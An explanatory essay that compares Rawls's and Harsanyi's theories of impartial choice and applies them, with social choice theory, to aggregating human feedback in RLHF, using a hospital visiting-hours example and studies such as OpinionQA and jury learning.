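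Harsanyi also denied that Rawls's choosers can avoid probabilities. If someone is offered a free $100 bet either on or against a candidate, her choice shows whether she thinks he has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, someone who uses maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain. On the ward, a chooser who maximises expected utility would prefer Y only if she thought her chance of being the sleepless patient was above 4/9, or about 44%. There are three patients, so Harsanyi would ask why she should put it higher than a third. If X gave the first two patients 1,000 each and the third 5.9, she would need to be more than 99.9% sure of being the third to prefer Y, whereas maximin would still select Y.

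Harsanyi's moral counterexample to the difference principle is a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough of an antibiotic for one. The first patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The second is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with it. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle would require giving the drug to the second patient because he is worse off, although it would do the first much more good. Rawls thought a utilitarian who favours whoever would gain most treats the others merely as means. Harsanyi answers that a doctor who treats the first patient isn't using the dying man, since he had no prior claim on the drug. He adds that if it is wrong to sacrifice a small need to a large one, it must be worse to sacrifice a large need to a small one.

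Rawls responded in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi asked how many people have to be involved before morality changes. That isn't quite fair to Rawls, who treated institutions differently because they shape people's whole lives and people can't easily leave them. But Harsanyi's example also applies to institutions. A national health service has to decide whether to spend first on the patients who would benefit most or on those who are most hopelessly ill, and Rawls's distinction is no reason for it to choose the second group.

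Harsanyi accepted that the two theories agree in most situations, and that maximin can be a useful approximation in work on taxation, where it needs less information about people's utilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow also questioned the step from the original position to maximin. Richard Arneson, in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, calls the result a standoff. He doesn't find the argument for maximin compelling, but he thinks Rawls showed that total utility is only one of many things morality might ask us to maximise. One could, for instance, give extra weight to the worst off without giving them absolute priority.

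Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what to model, though people often mistake this for a technical disagreement about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities because he wants to model autonomous people who owe one another reciprocity, while Harsanyi assigns an equal probability of being each person because he wants to model an impersonal judgement in which it makes no difference who is who. This seems right, and it means that not knowing one's own place doesn't by itself determine a decision rule. Anyone who uses a veil of ignorance to choose principles for an AI system also has to decide how the people behind it should treat risk.

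### Whose view is the view from nowhere?

Both theories assume that someone who sets aside her own position is left with a neutral viewpoint. Philosophers call this the view from nowhere, after a book by Thomas Nagel. Neuman (2026) summarises the main objections to it in *Justice After Identity*. Young (1990) argued that the ideal of impartiality suppresses differences between people and lets dominant groups present their own standpoint as universal. Charles Mills argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that the real social contract was often an agreement among white people to dominate others. He thought that philosophers who begin by assuming that citizens are free and equal may therefore fail to understand the institutions they live under.

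Rawls describes the people behind the veil of ignorance as "heads of families", a choice that Harsanyi mocked in passing in his review of Rawls's book. The veil stops these people from knowing their class or their talents, but Rawls had already pictured each of them as the person who speaks for a household. Feminist critics such as Susan Moller Okin complained that theories of this kind neglect housework, care and power within the family. Rawls only had to take a familiar arrangement for granted for this to happen, without anyone being biased in his own favour.

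Rawls's defenders can reply that the veil hides a person's own race and sex but not the existence of racism or sexism, which are general facts that everyone behind it should know. That is a good reply to the claim that Rawls asks people to forget injustice. But someone still has to decide which general facts to include, and people tend to leave out the ones they have never noticed.

Amartya Sen wants impartial judgement to include the views of people from outside the society. He calls Rawls's approach "closed" impartiality because the only judges are members of the society that will live under the principles. The veil can remove each member's bias in his own favour, but not a prejudice that they all share. Rawls's approach also leaves out foreigners whom the decision affects. In *Closed and Open Impartiality* (2009), Sen proposes an "open" impartiality that he finds in Smith. He has claimed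 since 2002 that his theory of justice comes from Smith's spectator (Bréban and Gilardone, 2020). Smith observed that in ancient Athens even philosophers accepted the killing of newborn children because it was customary. Sen thinks that a spectator from elsewhere could have made them question it.

In Sen's scheme, outsiders contribute arguments but do not vote. A hospital that has never let relatives stay overnight might consult a nurse from a country where relatives routinely sleep on the ward. She has no vote on the hospital's rule, but she can report whether the other patients on those wards get any rest.

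Smith's spectator may not be able to do what Sen wants. Smith thought that a man who had grown up entirely alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because other people are the mirror in which we first see ourselves. If so, an Athenian's inner spectator would also have learned Athenian customs. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, also finds tensions in Sen's reading of Smith. Elmore argues in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. Sen's practical advice to consult real outsiders holds despite these disputes, because their views don't have to be imagined.

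### Choosing a principle for an AI behind a veil

Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic structure, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports a disagreement about whether that structure includes private companies. The veil of ignorance still appeals to AI researchers because it might allow people who disagree about values to agree on how a system should behave. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose behind the veil. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

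Each participant joined a game in which four players harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others. A larger harvest earned a larger bonus, up to £1.50. An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests, and the participant had to choose the principle it would follow. It could maximize the total harvest by helping players in the dense fields, or it could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. About half of the participants chose before they knew which field they would have, and the rest chose afterwards. In most of the studies, the researchers said that the other three players were human, although they were computer programs.

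People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often. In the first study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high as in the other group, but with 209 people in the analysis, the plausible range was very wide, from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Participants in the second of these played the game in real time with an avatar.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were interested in people who had benefited from their first choice and would now lose by it. In the second study, 66% of the people who had chosen to help the worst off behind the veil kept that choice when they moved to a good field, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing that their field was poor. This is what one would expect if the veil works, since people who knew that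 they had a poor field could have chosen to help the worst off only because it benefited them. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, those who chose behind the veil were no more likely to keep their principle than those who did not (29% against 33%).

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. Among those behind the veil in the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices, by a rough statistical measure, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. They conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and isn't only a test of caution. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because people gave their explanations after choosing and could easily cite fairness to explain a decision to help the disadvantaged. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were bots,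 so no other person could benefit, but those behind the veil still chose to help the worst off more often than those who weren't.

In the fifth study, the researchers removed the descriptions and called the principles "A" and "B", leaving only charts of the results. People behind the veil still talked about fairness more than the others did, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the two groups' choices. The wording of the options therefore seems to matter a great deal, and anyone who runs such an exercise for a real system will have to choose some wording. The participants in at least the first four studies also all lived in the United Kingdom. The veil hid their fields from them but did not remove the assumptions they shared, which is the weakness Sen saw in closed impartiality.

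These results don't settle the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi. Most people behind the veil gave up some of their expected bonus to protect themselves or others from the worst result, which is closer to what Rawls predicted. But trees don't measure utility, and Harsanyi was arguing about what a rational person should choose. The participants also had only two options. In an older experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree unanimously on one of four principles for distributing income, without knowing which income they would get. Of these groups, 23 chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. One group chose Rawls's rule of maximising the lowest income, one chose to maximise the plain average, two chose to limit the gap between rich and poor, and seven couldn't agree. People who choose the popular compromise still have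 to agree on where to put the floor. The ward would have to reject X and adopt Y with a floor of 3, but would adopt X with a floor of 1.

### Models behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the Frohlich and Oppenheimer experiment with language models in place of the students. They assigned each model the role of a university student and limited its memory. The models ranked the four principles, discussed them in turns, and tried to reach a unanimous decision. Of 33 groups, 29 chose the average with a floor, and only three failed to agree. The models' individual rankings also moved towards the group's decision more than the students' had.

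The results changed when the researchers changed the set-up, which makes it harder to conclude that the models reason about justice much as people do. Of 33 groups of models from Chinese developers, 14 chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models. When the researchers wrote the student's role in English, 30 of 34 groups agreed to maximise the average income with a floor. When they wrote it in Spanish, 17 groups did, and 15 reached no agreement. This variation has no obvious counterpart in Rawls's theory, where the choice isn't supposed to depend on who is choosing.

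A veil may also affect a model differently from a person. The students wanted money, and the veil hid how much each would get, which they would otherwise have used in choosing. The models played for symbolic payoffs and had no income to protect. Their training data may well have included writing about Rawls, and even about this experiment. The models' choices are therefore probably better evidence of what people have written about fair distribution than of what someone with a stake in the outcome would accept.

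Neuman thinks a language model's lack of a personal position could be an advantage. People can't really forget who they are, and a rich person who imagines being behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A model has no class, sex or childhood to forget, but it has learned from the writing of people with many different ones. Neuman suggests it might reach impartiality by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls tried to reach it by taking them away. He calls this the "view from everywhere". He doesn't claim that models have such a view, and he lists other reasons why one might sound impartial. It could be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of the educated English-speaking institutions that produce much of that text, or using the language of fairness and inclusion because developers rewarded it for doing so.

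In the draft's abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people with models before and after fine-tuning, but the draft so far contains only a proposal and a design for testing it, with no results. Researchers would give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, as a rich or poor person, and as an employer or a worker. In the veiled conditions, the model wouldn't know which position it will occupy, or would have an equal chance of each. Neuman also wants to invent societies of "Orins", "Belans" and "Taves", so that the model can't rely on what it has read about familiar groups. Other scenarios would reverse real hierarchies by making a historically dominant group the poorest one. A model that reasons as Rawls did should then protect the group worst off in the story.

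The equal-chance condition would be especially informative for choices like X versus Y. A follower of Harsanyi would choose X when the chances are equal. Rawls's argument for Y depends on not knowing the chances, so a model that recommends Y in every condition, with the same paragraph about protecting the vulnerable, may be responding only to the word "fair". Comparing models before and after fine-tuning would help show where this pattern came from.

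Good results on these tests would not solve the problem that Young and Mills raised, because the training text overrepresents people who write a lot. Neuman accepts this. Developers could add more text from underrepresented groups, but they would then have to choose whether to weight each group by its size, its vulnerability or its past exclusion, and he says there is no neutral way to choose.

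## Combining many people's preferences into one

Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules both depend on knowing how well off each outcome would leave each person. A language model's developer usually knows much less. She has thousands of comparisons in which someone preferred one answer to another, and needs a single standard for training. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision, deals with this kind of problem, and researchers have recently applied it to RLHF.

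### Why combine them at all

The simplest argument for combining preferences is that a system has to act. The hospital needs a rule for tonight, and a model advising the manager has to put some answer first. RLHF also needs one score for each answer.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that ordinary RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared truth. That is reasonable when annotators check which of two summaries gets a date wrong. But when annotators want different things, fitting one reward model to all their choices amounts to holding a vote under a rule the developer chose unintentionally.

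The alternative to a stated rule is usually an unstated one. People who lose under a stated rule can at least find out why they lost and check whether it treated everyone's preferences alike. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect a principled method to also include more people's views, make it less likely that everyone overlooks something important, and win wider acceptance. These are predictions rather than results, since theirs is a position paper.

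### How a reward model counts votes

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer y a score r(y), and assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to another answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring answer a 60% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%.

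Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising a loss, which is a sum over all the comparisons:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds little to this sum if the preferred answer already has a much higher score than the other, and a lot if its score is lower. The formula doesn't include who made each comparison, so training produces one set of scores even when people want different things, and those scores may not match anyone's preferences.

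Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that those scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The ranking is the same as in an election by Borda's method, where a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower.

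Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the scores that minimise the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the total loss. This implies that each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the answer that won more often must have the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found this equality between predicted and actual win rates in a 1929 paper on ranking the players in a tournament.

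### The hospital's votes

In the hospital example, 60 of every 100 people rank A (overnight visitors in all rooms) over B (single rooms only) over C (no visitors), and the other 40 rank B over C over A. If each person compares every pair once, the wins are as follows.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

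B has the most wins, so the reward model ranks it first, although A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A and A about 1.24 above C, so the model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when B actually won 40%. One score per answer can't fit all three results, and the unanimous win over C raises B's score.

Many people would be happy with B, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the worst outcome for 40%. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority, though critics complain that this also rewards bland answers. But the hospital never decided that it wanted a compromise, and B's lead depends on C being on the list. If the developer removes C, which nobody puts first, only A and B remain and the reward model ranks A first, even though nobody's preferences about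 visitors have changed.

Developers usually collect comparisons of whatever answers a language model happened to generate. Suppose the model writes four slightly different wordings of A, which people like equally well, and one version each of B and C. Each version of A wins 270 of its 500 comparisons and B wins 260 of its 500, so A ranks first again. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

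A common way of cleaning the data also changes the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority as noise. Training then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

Borda's rule also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If 21 of the 60 people who want A claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 119 and A comes first. A paid annotator who sees a few random pairs is unlikely to manage this, but an organised group of users who know their feedback goes into training might be able to.

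The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. That is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who can't afford college without the money. They also ran a small simulation in which some options were worth either a lot or nothing, with equal probability. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and differed from the options' average value.

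Even when people disagree, the reward model can still rank answers by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for each answer, except for some unusual distributions. Roughly, pooling preferences is safe when no answer is more divisive than the others. They also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

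### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. The rule must work whatever rankings people submit, and it must produce a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree. The group's preference between two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

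The hospital's reward model violates independence, since A and B changed places when C was removed from the list. Conitzer and colleagues say that independence is the condition to weaken to avoid dictators and small groups with a veto. Weakening it seems acceptable, because B's unanimous win over C is some evidence of how many people find B acceptable, and the hospital might reasonably want to use that evidence. But the hospital would then need a good reason for comparing those three options and not others, and a random sample of generated text doesn't provide one.

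Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. A hospital that somehow knew how much a night's sleep or company was worth to each patient could use Harsanyi's average, but comparisons don't contain that information.

Once a developer gives up independence, she has many rules to choose from, and they can pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called P, Q and R. Four voters rank them PQR, four PRQ, nine QRP, four RPQ and two RQP. Borda's rule puts R first. Instant run-off eliminates R, which has the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11.

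A third method, ranked pairs, puts Q first. It starts with the majority votes, which form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent: P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest result, P's win over Q, which leaves Q over R over P.

### When training overrules everyone

A reward model that can give any answer any score will at least score one answer above another when everyone prefers the first, because the first has the higher Borda count. Real reward models can't set each score independently. They also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they compute scores from features of the text, and changing one answer's score changes others too.

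Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of known features and training adjusts only the weights. They tested this setup against two axioms, which in social choice theory are requirements that a good rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one answer above another if every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model's features allow it.

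They proved that Bradley–Terry training can violate both, even when it has every annotator's complete ranking. The proof covers a wide family of convex losses. In a simplified version using the hospital again, the two features are visit length and chair comfort. Annotators rank three proposals: long visits and good chairs, medium visits and good chairs, and short visits and poor chairs. Sixty percent rank them in that order and 40% rank them in reverse. The fitted scores are about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Shortening visits from long to medium lowers the score by 0.27 when the chairs stay the same. Shortening them from medium to short lowers it by another 0.27 even though the chairs also get worse, so the model gives the chairs no weight.

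Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each proposal, which barely changes the weights. The copy of the last proposal has slightly shorter visits and slightly better chairs. The majority prefers it to the original because they care far more about the chairs than about the length of visits, and the minority prefers it because they want shorter visits. The model still scores the copy lower than the original because only the length of visits affects its scores.

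Training on majority choices alone restores majority consistency in this setting. But Ge and colleagues proved that with linear scores, no rule based only on majority choices can guarantee unanimity. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top, without ever contradicting a unanimous preference. It gives first place to the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an answer first whenever more than half of the annotators do, which in the hospital means choosing A. Someone who thinks B is fairer could reasonably consider that a fault.

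Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they weren't trying to outperform existing systems. Many developers train the features along with the weights, which the proof doesn't cover, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that finds unanimity also fails in richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that can handle incomplete preferences and majority cycles. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry training does. How to run it efficiently with many answers is still an open question.

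### How much average welfare gets lost

A developer might care less about axioms than about whether people get answers that are good for them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a method can fall short of the highest possible average utility, which was Harsanyi's standard. In their model, each user has her own utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. She compares answers using her own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β controls how reliably she picks the one she likes better. She chooses almost at random when β is small and nearly always picks the answer she likes better when β is very large, even if the difference is slight.

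A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 3 means that users might get, on average, only a third of the utility that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5, and 11% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The other 89% get 0 from the special answer and 0.05 from each of the others. The large group's slight preference and the small group's strong one cancel out, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.11 and the others about 0.044, but a developer could not tell which answer was special, however many comparisons they collected.

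In general, when there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit:

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 5, the limit is about 2.5, and for large β it is close to β/2. The limit rises with β because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better she thinks it is.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the limit. With the usual penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

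Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential result with an example in which most people love an answer c that the starting model almost never gives. Annotators mostly compare two other answers, a and b, with c, and both nearly always lose. Answer a is slightly useful to the majority, while b is useful only to a tiny group of devoted supporters. Because of their votes, b loses to c slightly less often than a does, so b gets the higher score. The penalty keeps the model from moving to c, and training pushes it towards b, which is useless to almost everyone.

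This worst case arises only when annotators compare answers very unlike those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the starting model's. They also note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so its top model could in principle serve the average user much worse than another model on the list.

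Results can be good on average but very bad for some people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines guarantees for groups.

Developers could also reduce the loss by collecting a little more information from each person. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care which of two answers it gets looks the same as one split evenly between people who strongly prefer one answer and people who strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, given some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

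### Lotteries

Gölz and colleagues found that one method, Nash learning from human feedback, always meets their limit, whatever the starting model and however the developer chooses the pairs. This method doesn't score answers. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a developer first trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. She then trains the language model through a game between two ways of answering, in which the answer that people are predicted to prefer wins. The aim is an equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival beats more than half of the time. In the paper's main algorithm, the language model competes against a blend of itself and its starting version. The experiments use this algorithm to train models that summarise text.

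The guarantee holds because the game's equilibrium must win at least half of the time against any rival, including the way of answering that would give users the highest average utility. This limits how much worse the equilibrium can be than that rival.

If the set of answers is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras first considered the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), other people have rediscovered it several times since. For the 23 voters, the maximal lottery picks P with probability 3/11, Q with 7/11 and R with only 1/11, even though R wins under Borda's rule. Each of the three options breaks even against this mixture.

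The hospital's preferences contain no cycle. A beats both of its rivals, so the maximal lottery gives A all of the probability, and the 40% who need quiet get their worst outcome every time. Nash learning therefore spreads its answers when majority preferences form a cycle, but not merely because a large minority disagrees. Its guarantee about average utility doesn't lead it to choose B either, because the same rankings are compatible with either option having the higher average. The average would favour B if the patients who need quiet lose a night's sleep and the others hardly mind which rooms are open, and A if the patients who need quiet barely notice visitors.

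Nash learning avoids some of the problems with lists. Adding an exact copy of an answer does not change the lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that adding a very close copy can. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the method still finds the maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random.

### Protecting the group that loses

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compare what a group gets from a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone, and prove a lower bound on the difference. The bound is higher for groups with unusual preferences and for groups that make up a small share of the population. They call this an impossibility result, but it is less surprising than that name suggests, because if groups want different things, any single model will disappoint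 some of them, including one trained by the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

That method first sorts annotators into groups without group labels, alternating between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting a separate reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. This is the maximin rule from Rawls's argument, with groups of annotators in place of social positions.

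In one experiment with film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about brevity. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method did better with both the small model GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025) lists practical drawbacks: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and several reward models require more computation than one.

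Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult, because a group's comparisons fix only the differences between its scores. Adding 10 to every score in the quiet patients' reward model would change none of its predictions, but it could make those patients look like the best-off group in the hospital. Before applying maximin, a developer has to decide where zero lies for each group and whether one point means the same to both. Harsanyi faced the same problem when he compared one person's utility with another's, and pairwise comparisons don't solve it.

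### Choosing a rule in the open

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to decide deliberately who gives feedback, which options people judge, what form their judgements take, and how to combine them. They don't recommend a particular rule. They suggest that feedback should be natural for people to give, informative about what they value, and usable in training. Asking annotators to sort answers alphabetically, for example, would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about their values. The combined result could be a single answer, a probability for each answer, or a short list that represents the range of opinion.

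Some researchers in 2026 tried to make the choice of voting rule an ordinary engineering decision. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed loss functions that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts as few individual preferences as possible. A developer could then change the voting rule by changing the loss function.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) finds that social choice mechanisms are still rare in RLHF, which resolves disagreement among annotators only implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the proposed connections between social choice and RLHF have appeared only in preprints and aren't settled practice.

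The comparison with voting is also limited because an election has a fixed list of separate candidates, while a language model can produce an endless number of answers with no clear boundaries between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that the model changes while developers are still collecting the data.

A more basic objection is that no rule for combining preferences is neutral. Borda's rule favours compromises, Copeland's favours majorities, and maximin favours whoever is worst off. Someone who knows how people will vote can therefore get the outcome she wants by choosing the rule. A hospital manager can get A by using Copeland's rule or leaving C off the list, or get B by using Borda's rule and keeping C on it.

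All of this is true, and Arrow's theorem means we can't expect to find a rule that avoids it. But the objection applies equally to developers who have never thought about voting rules, because *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* is right that every training objective of this kind contains a voting rule. Developers can at least choose theirs openly. If the hospital has to announce its options and its rule before anyone votes, the manager can less easily pick whichever rule suits him. The 60% can object beforehand to a rule under which A could win every contest and still lose, and the 40% can object to one that ignores how badly A would affect them.

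Announcing a rule for combining preferences doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. A reward model with restricted features can contradict even a unanimous preference, and later training can turn an option's narrow lead into near certainty. A hospital that announced a Borda count would still have to ask the finished model about visiting hours many times, in different words, and see how often it recommended B.

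## Training a model to keep the disagreement

Some researchers treat disagreement among annotators as information that training should preserve, so that people can decide later what to do about it. If a developer merges the annotators' judgements into one label or score before training, the model never sees the separate judgements, and that option is lost. Similarly, a hospital that lets patients vote on visiting rules can have only one rule at a time, but if it keeps every patient's ranking, it can recount them under another counting rule next year or find out which wards lost the vote.

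### Keeping each annotator's label

Researchers who work on language data call this approach perspectivism. Developers usually pay several people to label each example and treat the majority's label as correct. As Wu and Bodhwani explain, perspectivists deny that every subjective question has a single correct label. They keep each person's label, often with some information about that person, and use the disagreement in training, prediction or testing.

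A majority vote among annotators can discard a lot of disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with five people rating each comment. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, they conflicted 35.9% of the time. Some of that must be carelessness, but Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar levels of disagreement after allowing for such errors. In the same line of research, a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test took account of the minority's labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

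One remedy is to train the classifier to predict how people would split, for example that 60% would call a comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues think this is hard to act on, because a moderator also needs to know who disagrees and why. A forum for LGBTQ+ people might reasonably give their judgement more weight when a comment may be transphobic.

Jury learning predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts what each subscriber will think of a film. The system combines numerical summaries of the comment, the annotator, and each group she belongs to. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the group summaries supply some of the missing information about each annotator. The individual summary lets the system predict a rating for her that differs from her group's.

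The user then chooses a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts their ratings, and takes a majority vote or an average. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict and how often the juries disagreed. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

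Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels. That is a clear improvement, but 0.62 is still large when "not toxic" and "slightly toxic" are 1 point apart. The jurors also never see the comment, so they can't object if the system mispredicts their ratings.

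### Measuring the distance from a population

To compare a language model with a population, researchers usually give it a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigns to each option. They then need a measure of how far those probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each option. Let P(y) be the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) the model's probability for it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

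TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This is the amount of probability that would have to move from some answers to others to make the two match. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both P and Q with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts another. With base-2 logarithms, JS ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Some papers report its square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

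At the hospital, the target for first choices is 60% A and 40% B. The hospital's reward model ranked B first, so a language model trained hard enough on its scores would always recommend B. That model's total variation distance from the target would be 0.6 and its JS divergence about 0.40, compared with 0.4 and about 0.24 for a model that always recommends A. Always recommending B may still give people better advice, but it poorly reflects their first choices.

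Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone wanted A, a model that always output B and a model that always output C would both have a total variation distance of 1, although B (opening the single rooms) is much closer to what people want than C (banning visitors). *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it has to move. A to B is one step, and A to C is two.

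### Whose opinions models echoed

Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans about topics such as guns, health and privacy. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

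Models that had only been through pretraining gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, and their answers varied much less. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people, while the older pretrained model davinci scored about 0.77 for both. Text-davinci-003 matched even liberals less well than davinci did because it put nearly all its probability on the most common liberal answer, and liberals don't all agree.

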